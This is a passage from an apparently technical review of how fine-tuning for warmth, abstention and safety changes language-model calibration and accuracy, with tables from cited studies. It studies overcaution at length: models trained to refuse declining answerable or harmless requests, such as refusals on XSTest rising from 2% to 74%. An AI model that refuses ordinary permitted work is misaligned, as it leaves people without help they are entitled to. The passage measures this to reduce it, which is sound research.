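| Slightly underconfident | 77% | 80% → 73% | −3 → +4 points | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.161 → 0.199 |
| Clearly underconfident | 70% | 80% → 73% | −10 → −3 points | 0.10 → 0.03 | 0.170 → 0.198 |

The last model becomes better calibrated because it becomes less accurate, so its lower ECE doesn't help the user. The Brier score, which gets worse in all three rows, reflects this. ECE would stay the same for a model that started 3.5 points underconfident and ended 3.5 points overconfident.

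Chat models are usually overconfident to begin with, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU, so the first row is the most likely case. The same reasoning gives a rise of about 12 points instead of 7 when users are sad, and 27.5 points for Qwen when a sad user holds a false belief.

In a real model, confidence varies between answers, so the effect on calibration depends on which answers become wrong. Suppose an underconfident model gives 0.60 to half its answers, of which 70% are right, and 0.80 to the other half, of which 90% are right. Its ECE is 0.10. If both halves lose 7 points of accuracy, the ECE falls to 0.03. If the same number of new errors all fall in the more confident half, accuracy there drops to 76% and the ECE is 0.07. Discrimination also nearly disappears, because answers given 0.80 are now right 76% of the time and those given 0.60 are right 70% of the time. Average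 accuracy falls by 7 points in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The assumption that confidence stays the same is also untested. It could rise, since SFT on replies with familiar content may sharpen the probabilities of facts the model has already learned. Hedging could also lower it. One warm reply to a medical question said the symptoms "could point to" bipolar disorder and that only a professional could decide. If such hedging lowered stated confidence by 7 points on average, the gap wouldn't widen. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), which gave models different personalities and had them judge the relevance of search results, found that the effect on confidence varied from model to model, and there is no good reason to expect warmth training to be more uniform.

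### Multiple-choice letters and upset users

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training left scores on MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems almost unchanged. They name one exception, Llama 3.1 (8B), which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o's 2.1-point loss on MMLU was small but larger than chance would easily explain. The largest loss on GSM8K was 2.7 points, for Mistral Small.

For these five models, MMLU was a poor guide to performance on open questions. Mistral Small lost nothing on MMLU but 15 points on plain open questions, while the small Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU and almost nothing on plain open questions. Some of the Llama's MMLU loss may be due to formatting, because a program searched its replies for the chosen letter, and Cheung and Yang say warm models follow multiple-choice formats less reliably.

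An ECE computed from answer letters could miss the damage for the same reason. The test reads the letter probabilities before the model has written anything. In conversation, the model first writes an opening o and then an answer a to the question x, so the probability of the answer is

p(a | x) = Σ p(o | x) × p(a | x, o),

where the sum runs over all openings. Warmth training can change how often the model opens by validating the user, p(o | x), even if it leaves the answer that follows each opening alone. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time after a neutral opening and 60% after a validating one. If training raises the share of validating openings from 4% to 40%, accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. A letter test allows no opening, so accuracy and ECE would stay where they were. This is only a possible mechanism, but it would produce the pattern seen in Mistral Small.

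Letter tests also contain no upset or mistaken users, which was a limit of Sahoo's experiment too.

To test for this problem, a researcher could ask the model each question in four versions: plain, with a neutral remark, with a sad remark, and with a sad remark plus a false belief. The model would answer in free text, and a grader would mark each answer. The researcher would then measure the model's confidence in that answer by asking it within the conversation and by computing P(True) in a fresh prompt without the emotional remarks. The answer has to appear in the same speaker's turn every time, since models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

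Results should be reported separately for each version. If 10% of users are sad and the model is 22 points overconfident with them but 10 points overconfident with everyone else, the overall figure is 11.2 points, only 1.2 points above the figure for everyone else. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC would show whether confidence had become too high or had stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. With 500 questions per version, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models would be about 2.7 points, so a true shift of 7 points would usually be visible. To attribute that shift to warmth, the researcher would also need a copy of the model trained on the original replies.

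## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Training a model to decline questions it can't answer changes which questions it answers, while fine-tuning for tone or warmth mostly doesn't. This makes the effect on calibration hard to measure, because a model's calibration error can fall when it stops giving its worst answers, even if none of its probabilities change. (Refusing harmful requests is different, because the model often could answer those.) When researchers compared trained refusal with a simple confidence threshold at the same number of answers, the threshold usually did at least as well, provided they had also trained the model for accuracy.

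### R-Tuning

The usual method comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023), which argues that ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to guess, because the training set gives an answer to every question, including ones whose answers the model doesn't know. R-Tuning first tests the model once on each training question and checks its reply against the answer key. In the main version, each training example keeps the correct answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model answered correctly in the test and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A second version replaces the answers to the missed questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". The model then goes through ordinary SFT on these examples.

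The second version produces real refusals, so its drawbacks are easier to see. The table shows results for LLaMA-13B, a base model, on ParaRel (short factual questions) and MMLU. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of the untuned model's right answers that the tuned model lost by refusing.

| Test | Questions answered | Right among those | Untuned model on the same questions | Untuned model on all questions | Right answers given up |
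|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 44% | 87% | 79% | 42% | 17% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 30% | 76% | 69% | 34% | 40% |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43% | 57% | 56% | 41% | 43% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48% | 67% | 63% | 48% | 37% |

On familiar ParaRel topics, the tuned model was right on 87% of the questions it chose to answer, about twice the untuned model's accuracy on the full test. But the untuned model got 79% of those same questions right, so about four fifths of the improvement came from choosing easier questions. The tuned model also declined to answer many questions it could have got right, especially on new topics. Some of this loss is harmless on MMLU, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time and some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

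Zhang, Diao and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE), using a variant of R-Tuning that applies the "unsure" label to the half of the training questions on which ten sampled answers disagreed most. The variant had a lower ECE than ordinary SFT in all twelve comparisons, with a range of 0.018 to 0.212 compared with 0.200 to 0.291. The researchers conclude that learning uncertainty improves calibration. However, they also measured confidence differently for the two methods, using the share of ten sampled answers that agreed for ordinary SFT and the trained "sure" reply for the variant. The results are good evidence that the trained reply is better calibrated than a vote among samples, but they don't show that R-Tuning improved the probabilities of the answers themselves.

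Changing a small share of the training examples may be enough to change how often a model declines to answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the replies to 2.5% of the examples in an SFT dataset, choosing those they estimated to have the most influence on declining. Across four open models, "I don't know" replies made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and confident answers made them decline fewer. A developer who builds a dataset for tone could presumably change how often a model declines by accident, although rewriting randomly chosen examples had a weaker effect.

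### Why models refuse questions they can answer

A model over-refuses when it declines a question it could have answered correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that refusal tuning based only on correctness cut the share of TriviaQA questions a model answered correctly from 45% to 29%. They attribute the drop to two conflicts in the training data.

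They call the first a static conflict, in which similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model is right half the time on each of two questions about neighbouring capitals. If a researcher asks each question once, there is a 50% chance that one keeps its answer and the other becomes "I don't know". The model represents the two questions in nearly the same way, so training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. Zhu and colleagues found that, across several models and datasets, a substantial share of the "I don't know" examples closely resembled a question that kept its answer.

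The second is a dynamic conflict, where labels become outdated during training. Fine-tuning can make a model better at questions it used to miss, but the dataset still trains it to refuse them. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model improved on 69% of the questions where the right option had started with a probability below 0.5.

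That figure probably overstates how many labels went stale, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as an improvement even though the model would still answer wrongly. On TriviaQA, where correctness was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved. R-Tuning's main version has the same problem more directly, because it teaches the model the right answer while telling it to be unsure of that answer. Labels can also go stale because the model gets worse. In the solve-or-pass training by Yang and colleagues, the model lost skills after the researchers had set its labels.

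The proposed remedy, CRaFT, begins with a short trial run of fine-tuning. It then drops the missed questions on which the model was improving. It assigns the answer "I don't know" to the remaining missed questions on which the model was least certain. It also keeps the correctly answered questions on which the model was most certain. This removes many of the near-twins, but it also removes confident errors from the refusal examples, where a refusal would help most.

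The results for Llama 3 (8B) show why a method like this is hard to judge. The last two columns can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 33% |
| | Refusal tuning by correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 25% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 15% |
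| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 33% |
| | Refusal tuning by correctness | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 23% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but it gave fewer right answers than the simpler method in seven of eight combinations of model and test. Their case for it rests on a combined score,

score = R − W × (R₀/W₀),

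where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ are the shares before. A model that refused at random would score zero. On MMLU the untuned model gave about two right answers for every wrong one, so each wrong answer cancels two right ones, and CRaFT scores 34 points against 20. CRaFT clearly makes the answers more reliable. Because it also answers far fewer questions, though, the score doesn't reveal whether it chooses its refusals any better.

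### Refusal and calibration measured together

Many chat systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal and calibration in the same models in this setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in five ways and tested each version with no documents, ten irrelevant documents, and one useful document among nine irrelevant ones. They measured confidence mainly by the agreement among 16 sampled answers.

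One of the five versions was R-Tuning. The other four had documents in their training prompts. The "irrelevant documents" version learned to answer only if it had already known the answer without help, and otherwise to say "I don't know". Two other versions, one trained with useful documents and one with both useful and irrelevant documents, learned to always answer. The last version was trained on a combination of examples from the "irrelevant" and "both kinds" versions. Each cell below shows the over-refusal rate, followed by a Brier score that covers both refusals and answers.

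| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0%, 0.245 | 35.5%, 0.325 | 0.0%, 0.079 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5%, 0.191 | 67.8%, 0.408 | 6.6%, 0.127 |
| Irrelevant documents | 3.9%, 0.226 | 27.0%, 0.216 | 17.1%, 0.164 |
| Useful documents | 0.0%, 0.169 | 0.0%, 0.204 | 0.0%, 0.068 |
| Both kinds | 0.0%, 0.167 | 0.0%, 0.189 | 0.0%, 0.085 |
| Combined | 0.0%, 0.181 | 2.0%, 0.217 | 0.0%, 0.094 |

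R-Tuning raised over-refusal in all three settings, but the model's Brier score improved without documents and got worse with them. With ten irrelevant documents, 29% of the answers the model gave were right, up from 17% before R-Tuning, so the worse score presumably comes from its many mistaken refusals.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training with documents reduces over-refusal. That is true when every document is irrelevant, but in the other two settings the version trained only on irrelevant documents refused more answerable questions than the untuned model, apparently because it had learned to ignore documents, including useful ones. The two versions that learned always to answer had the best Brier scores, but they avoided over-refusal only by never refusing. With irrelevant documents, the version that had learned to refuse answered correctly or refused properly 62% of the time,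 compared with 40% and 43% for those two. Good refusals and good calibration didn't go together in this model, so a developer who optimizes one should check the other.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, tested existing models and trained none. The researchers took questions that leading models could answer from a passage and had language models edit the question or the passage. Some edits removed a key fact or introduced a contradiction, so the right response was to refuse. Milder edits left the question answerable. Each tested model had to answer or refuse, and a refusal had to give one of six reasons. A modified prompt also asked for the model's confidence.

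On the version with one passage per question, ECE ranged across models from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals and from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers. Confidence was closer to accuracy for refusals, but calibration was poor for both. More than 73% of responses carried the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were correct.

The scoring makes the refusal figures hard to interpret. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, so a model that was rightly certain it should refuse could still appear overconfident. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but identified the right reason 54% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its low rate of missed refusals came mostly from refusing too often. Muhamed and colleagues also found that versions of OLMo 2 trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) refused correctly more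 often than versions trained only with SFT. Training therefore affects this ability, but the comparison doesn't include calibration before and after.

### How refusals change ECE

The ECE for answers and the ECE for refusals are computed on different questions, and which questions fall in each group depends on what the model refuses. This matters even more when comparing a model before and after refusal training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.7. It gets 45 of the first group right and 25 of the second. The first group has no calibration error and the second is off by 0.20, so the ECE is 0.10. The table shows what happens to the ECE if the model starts refusing some questions while every probability stays the same.

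| Questions the model refuses | Questions answered | Right among those | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% | 0.100 |
| 40 at 0.7, of which half would have been right | 60 | 83% | 0.033 |
| 40 at 0.9, of which 36 would have been right | 60 | 57% | 0.167 |
| The 25 at 0.7 that would have been wrong | 75 | 93% | 0.100 |

In the second row, ECE falls by two thirds because most of the badly calibrated group is gone. In the last row, the model refuses exactly the right questions, but ECE doesn't improve at all. The remaining answers at 0.7 confidence are all correct, so the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident on them.

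To tell whether refusal training improved a model's choice of which questions to answer, a researcher has to compare its error rate with that of a model without the training at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. If the trained model answers 60 of 100 questions, the fair comparison is with the other model's 60 most confident answers. Otherwise, the more cautious model will usually look more accurate just because it skips hard questions.

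Equal coverage isn't enough to make ECE comparable. In the second and third rows, both models answer 60 questions, but one has five times the ECE of the other. To find out whether the probabilities themselves have changed, the researcher needs both models' confidence on the same questions, including those either model would refuse. A multiple-choice test allows this if the researcher reads the letter probabilities directly. R-Tuning's main version also allows it, because the model always gives an answer before saying whether it is sure.

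### Trained refusal and confidence thresholds at equal coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared three kinds of refusal training with confidence thresholds at equal coverage. They trained each model (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models reasoned before answering.

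The first method is R-Tuning. The second, TruthRL, is reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value in between for "I don't know" (0 by default). The third, UCPO, uses the same three outcomes but adjusts the reward for "I don't know" during training.

They tested thresholds on four confidence scores: the average log probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), semantic entropy from ten additional sampled answers, and the output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. They trained the probe on answers they had marked right or wrong. Their main results use semantic entropy and the probe. They applied the thresholds to the starting model and to a copy they had trained by reinforcement learning to answer accurately, with no reward for refusing.

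The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage differs between rows, so only error rates in the same row can be compared.

| Refusal training | Average coverage | Error, trained refusal | Starting model, entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
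| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (default) | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the starting model made fewer errors than R-Tuning or UCPO, without any fine-tuning. TruthRL beat it by more than 4 points. To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the error rate into parts:

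error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate on all questions. A is the number of errors training corrected minus the number it introduced, all divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, c is 0.727 and r₀ is about 0.398, so r₀/c is 0.547. TruthRL has an A of 0.061 and a D of 0.862, which gives an error rate of 16.2%. The entropy threshold does not change the answers, so its A is zero. Its D is 0.868, and its error rate is 22.1%. The two methods were almost equally good at choosing what to refuse, and TruthRL had the lower error rate because it answered better. Their average D over all nine combinations is also similar, at 0.843 for TruthRL and 0.846 for the entropy threshold.

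The result depends heavily on the choice of confidence score. In the same example, refusing the answers with the lowest token probabilities gave a D of 44%, barely above the 40% expected from refusing at random. Yaldiz and colleagues found that a model that reasons first gives a probability near 1 to whatever answer its reasoning reached, so that probability is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

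TruthRL lost most of its advantage when compared with the accuracy-trained copy. With the probe, the copy had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons (three versions of TruthRL in each of the nine combinations). Its average lead was 1.5 points, all of it from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points. The threshold is part of the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose, so they may not have found the best settings for competing methods. The two approaches seem about equal, which suggests that a model doesn't need refusal training to refuse well.

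These are error rates at a given coverage, not calibration errors. The study does show that accuracy training can damage a model's confidence signals. For Llama on TriviaQA at R-Tuning's coverage, this training raised the error rate of the entropy threshold from 7.1% to 9.7%, even though the model had become more accurate. With the probe, which the researchers refitted after training, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.0%.

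### What each method needs from calibration

Trained refusal is simpler to deploy than a semantic entropy threshold or a probe. The model answers or says "I don't know" in a single response, and the system around it needs no token probabilities, extra samples or access to internal states. A threshold on semantic entropy requires sampling ten more responses to every question and comparing their meanings. A probe adds almost no computation per question, but the developer needs access to the model's internal states and a set of labelled answers to fit it.

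The main advantage of a threshold is that the developer can change it after training. A medical service might accept far fewer errors than a trivia game, and one model could serve both with different thresholds. Trained refusal has a cut-off built in, and it is surprisingly hard to move. Under TruthRL's rewards, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats refusing when

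p > (1 + a)/2,

where a is the reward for "I don't know". The cut-off should therefore be 0.75 for a reward of 0.5, 0.50 for a reward of 0 and 0.25 for a reward of −0.5. With such different cut-offs, coverage should change a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA it was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%, and across the nine combinations it varied by less than 5 points in all but one. At a reward of −1, where refusing is never better than guessing, the model answered nearly everything, and a slight increase to −0.9 made coverage drop sharply.

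A developer can add a threshold to a model that already refuses, but the threshold can only make it refuse more, because the model gave no answers to the questions it declined. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes made fewer errors than their own method at low coverage, but more errors near the top of its coverage range.

The confidence score must discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers, but it only needs to be calibrated if the developer sets the threshold in advance instead of choosing it using labelled questions. The developer should refit the probe and check the threshold again after any further fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for tone.

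A model trained to say "I don't know" needs no confidence score once it is in use, but its training depends on its self-knowledge. SFT labels have to match what the model can answer at the end of training, and reinforcement learning works as intended only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. If later fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, its refusals may no longer match its abilities, and correcting them would probably take more training.

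## Training a model to refuse harmful requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests when answering could do harm, even if it knows the answer. Research on this training uses "calibration" in two senses. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence in its factual answers matches how often they are right. In the other, it is calibrated if its probability of refusing a request is accurate. Several studies have measured the calibration of refusals, but none seems to have measured the calibration of factual answers before and after safety training alone.

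Measuring the calibration of a refusal probability also requires choosing whether to compare it with how often the model refuses or how often it should refuse. Suppose a model gives each of 100 harmless requests a refusal probability of 0.9 and refuses 90 of them. That probability is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the model's behaviour, but it is 90 percentage points too high as an estimate of the chance that refusing is right.

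### Refusal tokens

A chat model can word a refusal in many ways, so its probability of refusing is spread over many sentences. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates the total by adding the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The list also includes "No,", which could begin a good answer to a yes-or-no question.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made the probability of refusal easier to read. They began every training response with one of two tags, one for refusals and one for answers. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model writes a tag first, and the softmax gives the probability of each. The developer chooses a threshold T, and the system writes the refusal tag whenever its probability is above T. Raising T makes the model refuse less often without retraining.

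They trained Llama 3 (8B) on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble the refused requests but deserve an answer. Only some of the refused requests were unsafe. Others were incomplete or unanswerable, or asked about the model's feelings. In a test on 1,379 requests, adding the tag cut refusals of contrast requests from 18.2% to 13.3%, even without a threshold. With the threshold T at 0.1, the model refused every unsafe request but also 22.8% of the contrast requests.

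Jain and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the refusal tag in three ways, before and after dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.

| Version of ECE | What it compares | Original | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The tag's probability and how often the model writes the tag | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Response-level | The predicted refusal rate and how often the responses are refusals | 0.27 | 0.23 |
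| Adjusted | As above, after rescaling probabilities to the lowest and highest refusal rates observed | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The versions differ because the tag doesn't fully determine the response. In one test, 29 of 1,048 responses with the refusal tag answered the request, and 46 of 323 with the answer tag refused it. So a model that was certain to write the answer tag might still refuse about 14% of the time. If 14% and 97% were the lowest and highest refusal rates, the adjusted version would change a probability of 0 to 0.14 and a probability of 1 to 0.97 before the comparison. The fall from 0.13 to 0.08 therefore leaves out part of the mismatch. For someone who used the scaled tag probability as the chance of a refusal, the relevant error would be the response-level figure of 0.23.

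With two tags, temperature scaling keeps the requests in the same order, so it doesn't improve the choice of what to refuse.

None of the three versions measures whether the model should have refused or whether its answers are correct. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. The model corrects the mistake when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when the threshold is high. The tag's probability could be perfectly calibrated in both cases.

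Guard models are separate classifiers that flag harmful prompts and responses. Research on them comes closer to measuring whether a model should refuse, because it compares the classifiers' probabilities with labels of what is harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling helped more with classifying responses, while correcting for the classifier's bias, estimated from an input containing only a space, worked better for prompts. These probabilities are only as useful as the labels, so a developer whose policy differs from them would need new labels.

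### Models that predict their own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. Gondil then made the same request in a new conversation and recorded what the model did. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings.

| Model | Correct predictions | ECE | Share of predictions with confidence 5 | Correct among those |
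|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 80.0% | 0.216 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

The table implies that Llama's less confident predictions were right about 94% of the time, more often than its most confident ones. Keeping only the most confident predictions would therefore have lowered accuracy. Llama's typical mistake was to predict a refusal and then answer.

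All four models did worse on requests that they refused only some of the time, with between 56% and 79% of predictions correct. Much of this drop is unavoidable, because if a model refuses one of a request's three wordings, giving the same prediction for all three can be right at most two thirds of the time. Gondil concludes that true ambiguity is rare because models refused almost no requests 40% to 60% of the time. But three wordings can only give refusal rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the design nearly rules out that middle range.

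The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering something related, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. A model can also predict its own refusals well without judging well which requests to refuse. If it refused everything and always predicted so with full confidence, its ECE would be zero.

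### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse many others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. They had the model write refusals to about 40,000 such requests, repeating the instruction to refuse more forcefully when it didn't comply. They then fine-tuned it on these refusals with LoRA.

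After four passes over the data, the model refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.5%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training data covered only politics. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, its refusal rate rose from 2% to 74%, nearly as high as on the political requests. The low rate of unsafe responses is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to recognize harm, because a model that refused almost everything would also have a low rate.

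This side effect can be avoided. The paper cites ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. The resulting model had an average unsafe rate of 5.6% on the same three benchmarks and a refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest.

López-Ávila and colleagues also reduced over-refusal by adding harmless prompts with helpful responses to the training data. In one comparison, the XSTest refusal rate was 15.2% after training on responses from an outside dataset and 5.2% after training on the model's own, checked responses, though the latter led to slightly more unsafe output on the safety benchmarks. Harmless prompts that closely matched the harmful ones helped most with requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful. They cut refusals of harmless political requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also cut refusals of the harmful counterparts from 91.9% to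 87.7%.

For the harmless examples, the training loss penalized any change from the original model's token probabilities. This could in principle also protect factual calibration, but the study didn't measure that effect.

The same problem appears in other models. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that handle Arabic. When the training data contained only refusals, three models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Mixing in helpful answers produced versions that refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then lowered both rates in Qwen2.5 (7B) and raised both in Llama 3 (8B), so neither model improved on both. Muhamed and colleagues found a similar trade-off among existing models answering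 questions from a passage. Models that mistakenly refused more often tended to miss fewer of the refusals they should have made (correlation −0.78).

Refusals can also spread to plain factual questions. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events that came after its training data or had unclear dates, its refusal rate on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal prevented the rise.

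### Factual accuracy and the order of training

The closest evidence on factual calibration comes from studies of broader chat training. Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning didn't significantly change ECE, but their preference data ranked responses to general instructions and didn't focus on safety. Huang and colleagues compared base and chat models, and safety data is only one of the differences between the two. The effect of safety training alone on factual ECE is therefore unknown, because the available evidence on such training concerns refusal rates and accuracy.

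Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most useful accuracy figures in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They trained three chat models to refuse unsafe requests, questions beyond their knowledge, or both in either order. They used CRaFT for the knowledge training and FalseReject for the safety training. FalseReject is a dataset meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing unnecessarily.

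| Model | Training | TriviaQA: right / wrong / refused | MMLU accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 63% / 20% / 17% | 62.9% | 26% |
| | Safety only | 49% / 19% / 32% | 57.4% | 12% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 57% / 12% / 30% | 61.8% | 15% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 42% / 8% / 50% | 46.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | None | 45% / 30% / 25% | 69.0% | 35% |
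| | Safety only | 39% / 21% / 40% | 67.5% | 20% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 45% / 12% / 44% | 70.5% | 18% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 41% / 15% / 44% | 61.5% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | None | 68% / 20% / 12% | 71.2% | 83% |
| | Safety only | 45% / 13% / 42% | 56.7% | 80% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 67% / 9% / 24% | 69.6% | 32% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 44% / 11% / 45% | 60.3% | 84% |

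Safety training alone made all three models refuse more trivia questions and give fewer right answers. Among the questions they still answered, accuracy fell from 76% to 72% for Llama, rose from 60% to 66% for Qwen and stayed at 78% for Gemma. The models had mostly become less willing to answer, and the reliability of their answers didn't change consistently. All three also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts, so a better XSTest score doesn't guarantee that a model still answers ordinary questions.

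The order of training made a large difference. When knowledge training came first, Qwen and Gemma kept nearly all their right answers on TriviaQA, and Llama lost about 6 points. When safety training came first, Llama lost 21 points, Gemma 25 and Qwen only 4. MMLU accuracy was also 9 to 15 points lower in this order. Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses answering in general, which stops the later knowledge training from being selective.

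Which training comes last may matter more. Llama refused 60% of harmless XSTest prompts after knowledge training alone and 75% when knowledge training followed safety training. It refused 12% after safety training alone and 15% when safety training came second. But the last training doesn't explain everything, because Llama answered more TriviaQA questions correctly after knowledge training followed by safety training than after safety training alone. Each model was also trained only once in each order, so repeated runs could change the size of the gap. Zbib and colleagues found no benefit from ordering, but they varied the order of examples within a file, and the training software then shuffled those examples.

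Researchers could fairly easily get the missing calibration measurement from the MMLU tests by recording the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters before and after safety training.

### A shared signal for two kinds of refusal

Son and colleagues also examined the models' internal states to learn why one kind of refusal affects the other. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, another asked for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's phone number, and the other two were matched versions that the model could safely answer. Subtracting the model's average internal state on the answerable prompts from its state on the refused ones gives a "refusal direction" for each kind of refusal.

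At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This second figure follows from the first, so it adds no evidence. For two directions of length 1 with similarity c, it is always √((1 + c)/2).

A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

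Some of the shared signal may only reflect that the model is about to write "sorry", since Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused or answered as intended. But adding either direction to a model's internal state generally made it refuse more of the answerable prompts, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. Safety training could therefore plausibly increase refusals of factual questions through a shared mechanism, but this result doesn't show whether the model's confidence changes on the questions it still answers.

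Conversely, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making a model more truthful weakened its refusal of harmful requests. The paper traced this to attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) involved in both behaviours.

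## Whether temperature scaling restores calibration

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, is the simplest way to correct a model that fine-tuning has made overconfident. It works well on multiple-choice questions like those used to fit T, but it is less reliable on other material and does almost nothing to calibrate the confidence a model states in words. Most of the evidence comes from models that had ordinary preference training. For narrow fine-tuning there are only small tests, such as Sahoo's matrix scaling of a sycophantic model and the temperature that Jain and colleagues applied to refusal tags.

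### What a temperature can change

Take a question with four options whose logits are 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit ÷ 2.5 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |

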